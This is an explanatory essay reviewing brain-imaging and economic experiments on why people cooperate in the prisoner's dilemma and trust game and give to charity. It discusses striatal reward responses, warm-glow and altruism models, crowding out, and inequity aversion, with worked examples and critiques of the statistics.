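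The researchers scored each investment by taking the proportional change in the investment and subtracting the proportional change in the trustee's previous repayment. An investor who raised the investment by 20% after the trustee had cut the repayment by 10% scored +0.30, which counted as generous. An investor who cut the investment after the trustee had repaid more scored below zero. These scores predicted whether the trustee would repay more or less next time (*r* = 0.56).

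Four areas of the trustee's brain responded more to both generous and mean moves than to neutral ones, as expected of regions that register any surprise. Only the head of the caudate, in the upper part of the striatum, responded more to generous moves than to mean ones.

When trustees were about to raise their repayment, the caudate response also came earlier as the game went on. In rounds 3 and 4 it peaked after they saw the investment, and by rounds 7 and 8 it peaked about 14 seconds earlier, before they saw it. In a separate experiment, 21 pairs played the same game outside the scanner while the trustees guessed each investment in advance, and their guesses became more accurate over the same rounds. Dopamine responses in conditioning experiments shift in a similar way, from following the reward to following a signal once the animal has learned that the signal predicts the reward.

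A simple learning rule shows why a known partner's cooperation should stop causing a response. Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, used one to model how 83 people played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In the model, a player starts by giving a new partner a 0.5 chance of cooperating. After each round, the player subtracts the expected chance from what happened (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection), multiplies the difference by a learning rate, and adds the result to the old expectation. With the average learning rate of 0.57, the rule gives the following for a partner who cooperates three times and then defects.

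| Partner's choice | Expectation before | Prediction error | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cooperates | 0.78 | +0.22 | 0.91 |
| Cooperates | 0.91 | +0.09 | 0.96 |
| Defects | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.42 |

By the third round, the partner's cooperation is hardly surprising, while a defection is more surprising than it would have been at the start.

The trust-game result fits this account, but it concerns the caudate, whose responses are weaker evidence of reward than those of the accumbens. The team also chose the caudate voxels because they responded to generous investments, then compared trustees who were about to repay more with trustees who were about to repay less. Generous investments usually led to higher repayments, so this selection produced part of the difference in response size between the two groups. The selection does not explain why the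 peak moved earlier, so the timing is more persuasive than the size difference.

### Choosing and waiting

The 2002 experiments linked returning a partner's cooperation with more activity in the caudate and the rostral anterior cingulate. Later studies have not confirmed this. In 2007, Rilling, Glenn and colleagues compared all decisions to cooperate with all decisions to defect and found no difference in the striatum, while the rostral anterior cingulate was more active when people defected. The 2002 team had singled out cooperation that followed a partner's cooperation, so the comparisons differ, but the change of direction suggests that the cingulate response is not a simple sign of reward. The 2007 team interpreted it as a sign of conflict, on the view that most people are inclined to cooperate and must overcome that inclination in order to defect.

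Thompson and colleagues gave people up to six seconds to choose and then made them wait three, six or nine seconds for the partner's answer, which makes it easier to separate brain activity during the choice from activity during the answer. Only the visual cortex responded differently when people chose to cooperate than when they chose to defect, and nobody has a good explanation for this. The researchers had expected activity in the caudate but did not find it.

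They did not find the striatum active during the wait either. This is surprising, because in money tasks the accumbens responds to cues that predict a reward, and someone who has just cooperated is hoping for one. After cooperating, people had more activity than usual in the right anterior insula, which could reflect hope or the fear of betrayal. After defecting, they had more activity in areas for movement and touch and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, which researchers associate with deliberate control. The results for the wait all used a more lenient statistical threshold than the results for the choice and the answer.

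Zajkowski and colleagues provide the best evidence that the accumbens is involved in choosing. Their participants each played 180 rounds with up to five partners at a time. New partners joined in about a tenth of the rounds, and about a fifth of the rounds were followed by a chance for the two players to end their connection. Mutual cooperation earned 30 points, defecting on a cooperator earned 60, cooperating with a defector lost 30, and mutual defection earned nothing. The partners were again programs that the players took for people. The players cooperated in 57% of rounds and copied their partner's previous choice in 70%.

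The team modelled the value of cooperating in each round as a sum of several terms, including the player's general inclination to cooperate, what the partner did at their last meeting (weighted by how well the player remembered it), and the forecast from the learning rule. With the average values the team estimated and the forecast held at its average, a player has about an 83% chance of cooperating if the partner cooperated in the previous round and 21% if the partner defected. Ten rounds later, the player has almost forgotten what the partner did, and the chance is just over half either way.

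In the 26 people scanned, activity in the accumbens area at the moment of choice rose with this computed value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also rose with it when the team tested a region defined from earlier studies of value (*p* = 0.016).

This does not show that choosing to cooperate is rewarding. The model sets the value of defection at zero and estimates the value of cooperation from people's choices, so a high value means only that the player was likely to cooperate. The analysis also covered every round, including rounds when the player defected.

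The value also rises with the partner's apparent trustworthiness, and so do the points the player can expect. If the chance that the partner cooperates goes from 50% to 80%, the expected return goes from 0 to 18 points for cooperating and from 30 to 48 for defecting. The accumbens would therefore show the same correlation if it responded to expected points.

Researchers know even less about starting cooperation than about returning it. Zajkowski and colleagues looked for regions that tracked the value of treating partners as they had treated the player, and found none. The value of cooperating with someone who defected last time, which is the nearest thing to restarting cooperation, correlated with activity across the frontal and parietal cortex and in the cerebellum. They did not report the accumbens among these areas. The players cooperated with 65% of new partners, but the team did not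 analyse the scans of those choices separately.

*Representation of economic preferences in the structure and function of the amygdala* (Fermin, Sakagami and colleagues, 2016) isolated the first move. Its 33 participants always chose first in a single game, and the partner saw the choice before replying. Moving first changes the incentives, so even a selfish player may cooperate. At the 2002 payoffs, if the partner is certain to answer defection with defection, defecting earns the first player $1, while cooperating earns $2 if the partner cooperates in return. Cooperating therefore pays better on average when the chance of that is above one half.

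The team sorted people into a "prosocial" group, who preferred outcomes that were good for both players, and a "proself" group, who preferred whatever paid them most. In the few seconds before they chose, the prosocial group had more activity in the amygdala and the proself group had more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Prosocial people also had more activity in the prefrontal area when they were about to defect. The researchers took this to mean that cooperation comes automatically to some people and that defecting takes thought. However, they examined only these two regions, so their experiment did not test whether starting cooperation activates the nucleus accumbens. None of these studies shows that the reward regions are more active when a person opens with cooperation than when the same person opens with defection.

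### Differences between people

If cooperation is rewarding, people with a stronger reward response should cooperate more. The 2002 experiments found this correlation in 17 women, and several later studies have looked for a similar link with other methods.

Rilling, Glenn and colleagues used questionnaires to measure psychopathic traits, such as callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. They did not recruit anyone with a diagnosis. Among the 15 men, those with higher scores on one of the two questionnaires cooperated less often (*r* = −0.58) and were less likely to cooperate again after both players had cooperated (*r* = −0.64). The relationships were not significant among the women.

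People with higher psychopathy scores also had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex when they chose to cooperate than when they chose to defect (*r* = −0.43). The team concluded that people low in psychopathy lean emotionally towards cooperation, while people high in it have to reason their way to cooperating.

The correlation appeared only with partners whom the experimenters had assigned to the player's own group using a bogus personality test. With partners from the other group it was −0.10. The team calculated 12 correlations for this region across the whole sample (two questionnaires, three scores from each and two kinds of partner), and two of the 12 were significant.

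Higher scores also went with a weaker caudate response to CC (*r* = −0.63) in an exploratory whole-brain search, which included only the 22 people who had experienced all four outcomes. That figure is for the strongest voxel in the cluster, so it almost certainly overstates the strength of the correlation. People's ratings of how happy mutual cooperation made them were unrelated to their scores. The team suspected that high scorers gave the answers they thought appropriate, but the ratings may equally have been accurate.

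Brandner, Güroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Happy for Us not Them*, asked whether people who respond more to other people's winnings are more cooperative. They scanned children and adolescents aged 8 to 19 while they picked one of two curtains to win money for themselves, their mother, their father or a stranger. The accumbens responded when participants won for themselves or a parent, but showed no detectable response when they won for a stranger.

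Afterwards, 92 of them played single games of the prisoner's dilemma on a computer. The team had preregistered the prediction that people with a stronger accumbens response to another person's gain would cooperate more with that person. The 91 people in this analysis did not show that pattern, with correlations of −0.04 for mothers, −0.13 for fathers and −0.14 for strangers. With this many participants, the data are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation above about 0.2.

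This is a better test than most because the team stated the prediction beforehand, defined the accumbens by anatomy and had a fairly large sample. But the team measured cooperation from only about six choices for each partner, and such a noisy measure makes any real correlation look smaller. The experiment also measured responses to wins that came from luck, and a person who takes no pleasure in a stranger's good luck may still be pleased when a stranger returns a favour.

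Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prosociality differences in neural reward processing during cooperation and competition*, used electroencephalography, which records voltages on the scalp. The method times brain responses very precisely but cannot show whether they come from a small, deep structure such as the accumbens. Forty people in pairs picked cards that hid zero, one or two stars. In the cooperative task, both players gained points if their cards totalled more than two stars and lost points if they totalled fewer. In the competitive task, the player with more stars gained points and the other lost them.

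The team compared the brain's responses to losses and gains about a quarter of a second after the result. Among people who described themselves as more helpful and considerate, the two responses differed more in the cooperative task than in the competitive one. Among the others, the gap between the responses did not differ significantly between the tasks.

The evidence is weak. The interaction had a *p*-value of 0.046, and other reasonable analyses gave 0.051 and 0.054. The cooperative task always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference. Participants also did not choose whether to cooperate. At most, the experiment suggests that winning or losing together matters more to people who care about others.

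### Cooperation or a good surprise?

The table below shows what a pure surprise account predicts for each of the four outcomes, using the 2002 payoffs and assuming the player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The last column also assumes that exploiting a cooperative partner makes the player feel guilty, and that the guilt is as bad as losing $3.

| Outcome | Player earns | Prediction error in money | Prediction error with guilt |
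|---|---|---|---|
| CC | $2 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| DC | $3 | +$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| DD | $1 | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| CD | $0 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

If only money counts, the error depends entirely on what the partner does, so CC and DC should produce equal responses. In practice DC should produce the larger one. People often defect because they expect the partner to defect, and a defector who thinks the partner has only a 25% chance of cooperating has an error of +$1.50 when the partner cooperates.

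In the gain games of Sun and colleagues, the ventral striatum responded more to mutual cooperation (CC) than to defecting against a cooperating partner (DC), even though DC pays more. In the 2002 study, the signal tended to fall after DC. Surprise about money alone therefore cannot explain the response. Adding guilt to the explanation fits the data much better, and any guilt worth more than $2 produces the 2002 pattern, with higher signals when the players' choices match and lower ones when they differ. The ratings collected by Sun and colleagues support including guilt, since the women felt most guilty after DC.

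The idea that cooperation is simply rewarding does not explain why the striatal response disappears when people divide losses, or why the response in the trust game occurs earlier as partners get to know each other. It also does not explain why choosing to cooperate so seldom produces more striatal activity than choosing to defect.

One finding from 2002 is some evidence against surprise as the explanation. After mutual cooperation (CC) with the free partner, players who cooperated again got cooperation back about 93% of the time. Another CC was therefore only about 14 cents better than they should have expected, but the signal still rose after it in most of the sessions where CC gave the largest response. The evidence is limited because the players may have been less sure of their partners than the 93% rate implies, and because the team had selected the voxels for their response to matching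 choices.

A combination of the two descriptions fits best. The ventral striatum seems to respond when the partner's answer is better than the player expected, and people count an answer as better partly for social reasons, such as having their trust returned or not having taken advantage of someone. On this reading, people do value mutual cooperation for more than its payoff, but the response mostly reflects the good news that the partner cooperated. There is much less evidence that choosing to cooperate is itself rewarding, and it rests mainly on the 2002 caudate result and a 2024 correlation that expected earnings could also explain.

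## How do economists explain costly cooperation and giving?

Economists describe what a person values with a utility function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. They assume that people choose the available option with the highest number. If players in a scanner value mutual cooperation for more than its payoff, their utility functions must include something besides their own money, such as the partner's earnings, the act of helping or equal treatment. These motives lead to different choices, so economists can test for them without a scanner. Most of these tests have involved gifts to charity.

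### What a donor might care about

Most charities supply what economists call a public good, something one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can withhold from people who didn't pay. Clean air is a standard example. Mayr, Harbaugh and Tankersley (2009) point out in *Neuroeconomics of Charitable Giving and Philanthropy* that help for the poor is also a public good. Everyone who wants poor people to be well fed benefits when somebody feeds them, whoever pays.

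In these models, *x* is the money a person spends on themselves, *g* is their own gift and *G* is the total the charity receives from everyone. In the pure altruism model, utility is U(*x*, *G*), so the person cares how much the charity has but not who gave it. In the warm-glow model, utility is U(*x*, *g*), so the person cares about the size of their own gift but not the charity's total. James Andreoni combined the two as impure altruism, U(*x*, *G*, *g*), in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). The 1990 paper also mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible reasons for giving, and economists have often used "warm glow" to cover all of them.

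### Crowding out

The models make different predictions about what happens when the state taxes donors and passes the money to the charity they support. Suppose a pure altruist has an income of 100, is the charity's only donor and has the utility function U = ln *x* + 0.25 ln *G*. The logarithms mean that an extra unit of money matters less the more there is already. At the best gift, moving a little more money from *x* to *G* brings no gain, so 1/*x* = 0.25/*G*, or *G* = 0.25*x*. Since *x* and *G* add up to 100, the donor spends 80 and gives 20.

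Now the state takes 10 from the donor and pays it to the charity. The donor has 90 left and the charity has 10, so *x* and *G* still add up to 100 and the donor still wants the charity to have 20. The donor therefore gives only 10, and the charity ends up with the same 20 as before the tax.

A warm-glow donor has ln *g* instead of ln *G* in their utility function and gives a quarter of what they spend on themselves. Before the tax they give 20 as well. After it they have 90 left and give 18, so the charity receives 28, including the 10 from the tax. The gift falls by 2 only because the donor is poorer.

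An impure altruist who splits the 0.25 weight equally between the two motives has utility U = ln *x* + 0.125 ln *G* + 0.125 ln *g*. The best gift after the tax is 15. The last column below shows crowding out, which is the fall in the gift as a percentage of the tax.

| Donor | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Charity's total after the tax | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
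| Impure altruist | 20 | 15 | 25 | 50% |
| Warm-glow donor | 20 | 18 | 28 | 20% |

Pure altruism also implies that extra donors add little to the total. If several people have the income and utility function of the pure altruist above, each gives 25/(*n* + 0.25), where *n* is the number of donors. Two people give 11.1 each, for a total of 22.2. A hundred people give about 0.25 each, for a total of 24.9, and the total never exceeds 25, however many people give. If people differ in how much they care about the cause, only those who care most keep giving.

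Moving money between donors doesn't change what they spend on themselves or what the charity receives either. If the state takes 10 from one of the two donors above and hands it to the other, the first gives 1.1 and the second gives 21.1. Each still has 88.9 to spend, and the charity still receives 22.2. But Andreoni concluded that, under impure altruism, taking money from less altruistic people and giving it to more altruistic ones raises total donations.

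Real donors don't behave like pure altruists. Mayr and colleagues cite figures showing that 89% of American households gave to charity in 2003, with an average of $1,620 among those that gave. In 1995 nearly half of households with incomes below $10,000 gave, although they would seem to gain more from keeping the money. Studies have also mostly found that government grants crowd out little private giving. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) reviews studies in which crowding out ranged from 5% to 28%.

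These comparisons can't show whether warm glow is the reason. Donors may not know how much the government has given, and the government may give more to a cause when the public also cares more about it.

### Laboratory tests

Andreoni therefore tested the question in a laboratory setting designed to make complete crowding out as likely as possible. Students in groups of three each had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. A table showed what everyone would earn. If all three put in three tokens, each earned 61 cents and none could earn more by changing their own choice. If all three put in six, each earned $1.09, but any one of them could then have earned $2.10 by putting in nothing. Students who cared only about money should have settled on three tokens.

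Other groups faced a tax of two tokens per student. The prediction was still three tokens each, two in tax and one by choice. Over 20 rounds, the 36 untaxed students put in 2.78 tokens on average, and the 36 taxed students put in 3.35, including the tax. The tax therefore raised the average contribution by only 0.57 tokens, which means that lower voluntary giving offset 71.5% of it (71.5% crowding out). Two further groups faced the same tax with differently arranged payoff tables, to check whether the layout affected the result, and they put in 3.35 and 3.50.

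The compulsory minimum of two tokens explains part of the gap. Untaxed students put in no tokens or one token in about 16% of their choices, which taxed students could not do. Raising all of those choices to two tokens would add about 0.25 tokens to the untaxed average, nearly half of the difference. Andreoni was aware of this problem and also compared how often each group made generous choices. Taxed students put in four or more tokens 39% of the time, compared with 26% for untaxed students, and the compulsory minimum does not explain that difference.

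A taste for giving would account for the extra generosity. But Andreoni also mentions an explanation from the economist Vernon Smith that doesn't require a warm glow. People may want to cooperate but hate being exploited, and the tax protects them because everyone knows that the others have put in at least two tokens. Some of the generosity may also have been an attempt to encourage the others to contribute, since the students played four rounds with the same partners before changing groups, and crowding out rose to 84% in the last of the four.

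Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, removed altruism as a reason to give. Each participant picked one of ten charities, which was going to receive $10 from the experimenter. The participant also had $10 and could give any part of it to the charity, but the experimenter's contribution fell by a dollar for every dollar the participant gave, so the charity always received $10. In one of the six sessions, both amounts were $15.

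A pure altruist should give nothing when the gift does not help the charity. Of the 102 participants who showed that they understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money they had. In earlier experiments where gifts did help the charity, the averages were between 30% and 49%, so Crumpler and Grossman concluded that warm glow accounts for a substantial share of giving.

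That comparison probably overstates the share. A pure altruist would give nothing, so people who misunderstand the rules can only err by giving. In the first two sessions, 77% of those who later answered the test question correctly gave money. In the remaining sessions, the experimenters set a short quiz just before the choice, and 51% gave. The first two sessions also let donors have their names sent to the charity, which may explain some of the drop, although the average gift hardly changed. Participants may also have wanted to save the experimenter money, or thought that the experimenter expected them to give. Still, confusion alone does not easily explain why about half gave even after the quiz had reminded them that the charity would gain nothing.

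Crumpler and Grossman also describe an experiment by Catherine Eckel, Grossman and Michael Johnston. Some participants learned that they had $18 and the charity $2, others that they had $15 and the charity $5. Giving did not fall when the charity started with more. When the experimenters instead explained that everyone had started with $20 and a tax had moved part of it to the charity, the tax crowded out giving completely. A pure altruist would have reacted the same way to both descriptions, because the split was the same. The team suggested that people get a warm glow from a tax they know they have paid, so they need to give less to feel that they have done their part.

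### How strong is the warm glow?

A single estimate of crowding out isn't enough to determine how much altruism and warm glow each matter. *Why Do People Give* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) shows that 80% crowding out is compatible with strong altruism and a weak warm glow, equal amounts of each, or no altruism at all. For example, a pure warm-glow donor who gives away 80% of their income will cut their gift by 80 cents for every dollar of tax.

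Crowding out also depends on how much the charity already has. For the impure altruist in the table above, it was 50% when the charity had no other support. If other people have already given 60, the same person's gift falls from 12.8 to 11.2 after the tax, which is only 16% crowding out. The charity needs the money less, so the pleasure of giving makes up more of the remaining motive. An experiment that measures crowding out at two levels of outside support can therefore separate this pleasure from concern for the charity's work.

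Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had suffered a severe fire. The student could pay for books that the American Red Cross would give to the child. A foundation gave a fixed amount towards the books, and nobody else gave anything. Each student made six choices with different amounts of money, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

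To measure crowding out, the team compared choices in which $6 had moved from the student to the foundation's gift.

| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| $4, then $10 | $46, then $40 | 97% |
| $28, then $34 | $46, then $40 | 82% |

The students would have looked like pure altruists in the first comparison alone, but not in the second. The evidence that crowding out fell is modest (one-sided *p* = 0.07). A related measure gave a clearer result. When the foundation gave an extra dollar and the student's own money stayed the same, students cut their gifts by 64 cents at the lower level and by 42 cents at the higher one (*p* = 0.013 for the difference). Pure warm-glow donors would not have cut their gifts.

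The team then fitted a utility function like the ones above, with weights on the student's own money, the child's total and the student's own gift that add up to one. The weight on the child's total was 0.594 and the weight on the student's own gift was 0.021. When they fitted the model to each student separately, they classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and eight as pure warm-glow donors, and could not classify seven. In a 2014 version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie estimated that between about 5% and a quarter of giving was due to warm glow. The higher figure comes from the person-by-person estimates, which give more influence to the few students with a strong glow.

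The model explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and Crumpler and Grossman's. The child had no other donor, so each student's gift made a visible difference, and in that situation even an impure altruist acts mostly from altruism. The same estimates imply that a student with $40 would give nothing out of altruism alone once others had given more than about $62, so any gift beyond that point depends on the warm glow. Most real charities have thousands of donors, so a person might care far more about the poor than about the pleasure of giving and still give to a large charity almost entirely for the pleasure.

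The experiments may also tend to find whichever motive they vary most. Crumpler and Grossman compare two earlier studies that used similar games for money and reached opposite conclusions. Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey found warm glow and no significant altruism, while Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Susan Laury found altruism that was not simply warm glow. In the first study, a player's cost of giving a token ranged from a gain of 2 tokens to a loss of 17. In the second, the cost was either one cent or three cents, and the benefit to the others ranged from 2 to 12 cents.

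### Is warm glow an explanation?

Critics can fairly call warm glow ad hoc. Economists added it because pure altruism wrongly predicted complete crowding out, so finding incomplete crowding out again is weak support for it. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues make this point, and note that the impure altruism model has hardly any other testable predictions without further assumptions. The fall in crowding out as others give more is a better test because nobody had designed the model to predict it. However, that prediction assumes that the motives contribute separately to utility, as in the formulas above.

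A second problem is that a term for the person's own gift can stand in for other motives. Mayr and colleagues discuss the possibility that people give to gain a good reputation, advertise their wealth or earn favours later. An economist could describe all this by adding *g* to the utility function, but a shopkeeper who gives because it attracts customers has no special taste for giving and would stop if customers stopped noticing. Both charity experiments kept choices anonymous, except that some participants could give their names, so reputation is unlikely to explain most of the gifts. However, anonymity cannot remove habits that people formed where reputation does matter.

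Evren and Minardi (2011) tried to give warm glow a firmer foundation by deriving it from assumptions about the choices people want to have. They concluded that someone who feels a warm glow values having a selfish option even when they do not intend to take it, because part of the satisfaction of giving $10 comes from having been free to keep it. This idea can be tested, since such a person should prefer choosing to give $10 to being forced to pay it, even though the money ends up in the same place. A brain-scanning experiment published in 2007 had already compared voluntary gifts with compulsory payments.

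### Preferences in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma used in the 2002 scans is also a choice about giving. Its payoffs are the same as if each player started with $1 and could either keep it or give it up so that the partner received $2. If both keep their dollar, each ends with $1. If both give, each ends with $2. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the partner has $3.

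Cooperating costs a player $1 and brings the partner $2. An altruistic player should therefore cooperate if they value each dollar the partner receives at more than half a dollar of their own. A player who gets a warm glow from cooperating should do so if the glow is worth more than $1 to them. Neither condition depends on what the partner does, so these players would cooperate even with someone certain to defect.

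Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different motive in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). In their model people dislike unequal outcomes, and a two-player version of the utility function is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which the partner is ahead) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no greater than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is below 1, so nobody would throw away money just to avoid being ahead.

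If the partner cooperates, defecting puts the player $3 ahead and is worth 3 − 3β, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when β is above one third. If the partner defects, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −3α, so defecting is better. Inequity aversion with β above one third therefore makes people conditional cooperators, who want to match their partner's choice.

This turns the dilemma into a problem of trust, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If α and β are both 0.7, a player should cooperate only when the partner is at least 74% likely to do so. That is a lot to expect of a stranger, but the free partners in the 2002 study easily met this threshold after a round of mutual cooperation. Inequity aversion is also consistent with the behavior of Andreoni's taxed students, since a compulsory minimum limits how far behind a generous player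 can fall.

The table compares the motives using illustrative strengths, each large enough to make cooperation the best reply to a cooperator.

| Outcome | Own money only | Partner's dollar counts 0.6 | Glow worth $1.50 | Inequity aversion, α = β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| DC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| DD | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −2.1 |

Under all three social motives, CC is the best outcome, but the ranking of the other outcomes differs. Altruism and warm glow make CD better than DD, because a player who cooperates with a defector has at least helped someone. Inequity aversion makes CD the worst outcome by far.

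Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) takes into account people's intentions as well as the payoffs. In Rabin's model, people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. A choice is kind if it gives the other player more than a fair share of what the chooser could have given them, and unkind if it gives less. At the 2002 payoffs, cooperating has a kindness of +½ and defecting has a kindness of −½, because each player can either add $2 to the partner's earnings or withhold it. Utility is money plus *k* × (partner's kindness) × (1 + own kindness), where *k* is how much fairness matters in dollars.

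In Rabin's model, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 0.75*k* and defecting 3 + 0.25*k*, so cooperating is better when *k* is above $2. If the partner defects, defecting is always better. Inequity aversion gives a similar result, but the two theories' predictions differ when a coin decides the partner's move, because an inequity-averse player would still care about the partner's earnings, while Rabin's player would see no kindness to repay.

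### Comparing the models with the first scans

If β is above two thirds, the outcomes under inequity aversion rank CC, DD, DC, CD from best to worst. This is close to the pattern measured in the striatum in 2002, where CC most often gave the largest response, followed by DD, while DC and CD rarely did. But a β that high means a strong dislike of being ahead. The highest value Fehr and Schmidt chose to fit earlier experiments was 0.6, at which DC is still worth more than DD.

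For a more detailed comparison, here are the contrasts that Rilling and colleagues used, for a region whose signal tracked each of the utilities in the table above.

| Contrast | Own money only | Partner's dollar counts 0.6 | Glow worth $1.50 | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | −2 | +0.4 | +1 | −2 |
| Partner's choice | +4 | +2.8 | +4 | +4 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.2 |

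The 2002 scans showed an interaction and no effect of either player's choice alone. Neither altruism nor warm glow produces an interaction, because each adds a value for cooperating that does not depend on whether the choices match. Inequity aversion does produce one, but it also predicts that the partner's choice should have an effect about as large. To remove that effect, β would have to exceed α by 4/3, so players would have to mind being ahead much more than being behind. Some of the women described guilt after defecting on a cooperative partner, which is consistent with this, but Fehr and Schmidt's model does not allow β to exceed α. The partner's choice may also have had an effect that the scans of 19 and 17 people missed.

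None of this makes the BOLD signal a measurement of utility. A utility function only has to put the options in the right order, so an economist can square or stretch the numbers without changing any prediction about a choice between certain outcomes. The contrasts, however, depend on the exact numbers. Suppose a region responds only to the player's own money, but with diminishing sensitivity, so that its signal is the square root of the payoff. The signal is then 1.41 after CC, 1.73 after DC, 1 after DD and 0 after CD. The interaction becomes +0.68, even though the region's response includes no dislike of inequality.

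Diminishing sensitivity to money cannot explain why CC produced a larger response than DC, because DC paid $3 and CC paid $2, and $3 is worth more than $2 on any such scale. But the larger response to CC may not mean that it had higher utility, because the striatal response may also depend on what the player expected.

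## Does giving to charity produce a warm glow in the brain?

A pure altruist should be just as pleased when a tax pays for a charity's work as when a gift does, while someone who gives for the warm glow should enjoy only making the gift. In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007), William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart looked for both motives by scanning people's brains during both kinds of payment.

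### Taxes and gifts in the scanner

The team gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while a screen showed a series of transfers that changed the woman's own account, the account of a local food bank, or both. Half of the transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the other half were voluntary, so she could accept or reject each one. The researchers told the women that a random draw after the scan would pick one transfer of each kind to carry out, so any decision could cost real money. They also said that nobody running the experiment would know what the women chose, so nobody could give to impress the experimenters.

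Each trial opened with a dot for one second. The screen then showed whether the transfer was compulsory or voluntary and how many dollars each account would gain or lose. Nine seconds later two button labels appeared, "accept" and "reject" on voluntary trials and "acknowledge" and "invalid button" on compulsory ones. The labels swapped places at random, so on both kinds of trial a woman had to find the right button and could not prepare a finger movement before they appeared. She then rated her satisfaction on a four-point scale.

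Some transfers gave money to the woman or to the food bank at no cost to the other. Nine combinations of amounts took money from her and gave money to the food bank. Every combination appeared three times as a tax and three times as an offer, so each woman had 27 chances to make a costly gift. The women accepted more often when the food bank would gain more and when the gift cost them less. They turned down 55% of the costly offers, so the food bank received about 10% less than it would have from the compulsory transfers.

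### Money for the food bank

The woman did not choose to give on the compulsory trials, so she had no gift of her own to feel a warm glow about. If her reward regions still responded to the food bank's gains, she must have valued the gains themselves.

The signal in the ventral striatum rose with the amount the woman received and with the amount the food bank received, in closely overlapping areas. Harbaugh and colleagues believed this was the first evidence that a tax for a good cause could activate regions known to respond to personal rewards.

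They then tested whether the response was related to generosity. They measured how strongly each woman's brain responded to her own gains and to the food bank's, using the compulsory trials in which only one side gained and nobody lost. They treated the two responses as estimates of how much she valued an extra dollar in each account. The ten women who responded more to the food bank's gains accepted 58% of the costly gifts on the voluntary trials, while the nine who responded more to their own accepted 31% (*p* = 0.015).

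The brain measure came from one set of trials and the giving from another, so this analysis is not circular. The difference between the two responses accounted for 27% of the variation in giving (a correlation of 0.52). With 19 people, that correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.79.

The brain measure is also not entirely specific to reward, because it includes the caudate and insula, which respond to other things too. It averages responses in six areas, the caudate, nucleus accumbens and insula on each side of the brain. When the team tested each area's two responses separately as predictors of giving, seven of the 12 relationships were significant.

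Mayr and colleagues later suggested that the two motives may be connected through learning. Adults praise small children for sharing their toys, which may give the children a warm glow, and over time they may come to feel the same pleasure whenever other people benefit. If so, the women's response to compulsory transfers may have started out as a warm glow, even though they had not chosen to give.

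Later experiments have not always found that reward regions respond, on average, to a charity's gains. *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* (Spaans, Peters and Crone, 2018) reports scans of 31 people aged 21 to 24 as they chose between two options with unknown outcomes. On average, the ventral striatum responded when participants won money for themselves, or for themselves and their chosen charity together, but not when only the charity won. The response to the charity's wins was stronger in people who said they enjoyed those wins and who scored higher on empathic concern.

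The same three researchers found much the same in 160 people aged 11 to 21 (*Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity are associated with donating behavior in adolescence*, 2020). The accumbens did not respond on average when only the charity won, but people with a stronger response gave more when they could donate afterwards. The charity won at the participant's expense, so pleasure at its win and disappointment at losing may have cancelled out. The 2007 experiment tested more cleanly whether people care about the charity, because the women saw some transfers that helped the food bank and cost them nothing. The link between a person's response and their giving has therefore been found more consistently than a response on average.

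### Choosing or giving?

To look for a warm glow, Harbaugh's team compared all the voluntary trials with all the compulsory ones. The women's satisfaction ratings were about 10% higher on voluntary trials, and three reward areas were significantly more active. The insula on both sides was slightly more active too, but the difference was not significant.

| Area | *p*, voluntary against compulsory | *p* after allowing for payoffs |
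|---|---|---|
| Left caudate | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Right caudate | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Right nucleus accumbens | 0.010 | 0.042 |

The last column corrects for refusals, which could make a region respond more on voluntary trials even if giving produced no warm glow. Suppose a region's signal rises by one unit for each dollar the woman gains and by half a unit for each dollar the food bank gains. A compulsory transfer of $20 from her to the food bank changes the signal by −20 + 10, or −10. If she can refuse and does, the signal does not change. The team entered both payoffs as $0 whenever a woman refused, which reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

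These results are not strong. The team tested six areas, and once payoffs are taken into account, none meets the threshold of about *p* < 0.008 that a strict correction for six tests would require. That correction is harsher than necessary, since activity in neighbouring areas tends to rise and fall together. Entering $0 for a refusal also assumes that refusing feels like nothing happening, but a woman who avoids a $20 charge may feel relieved.

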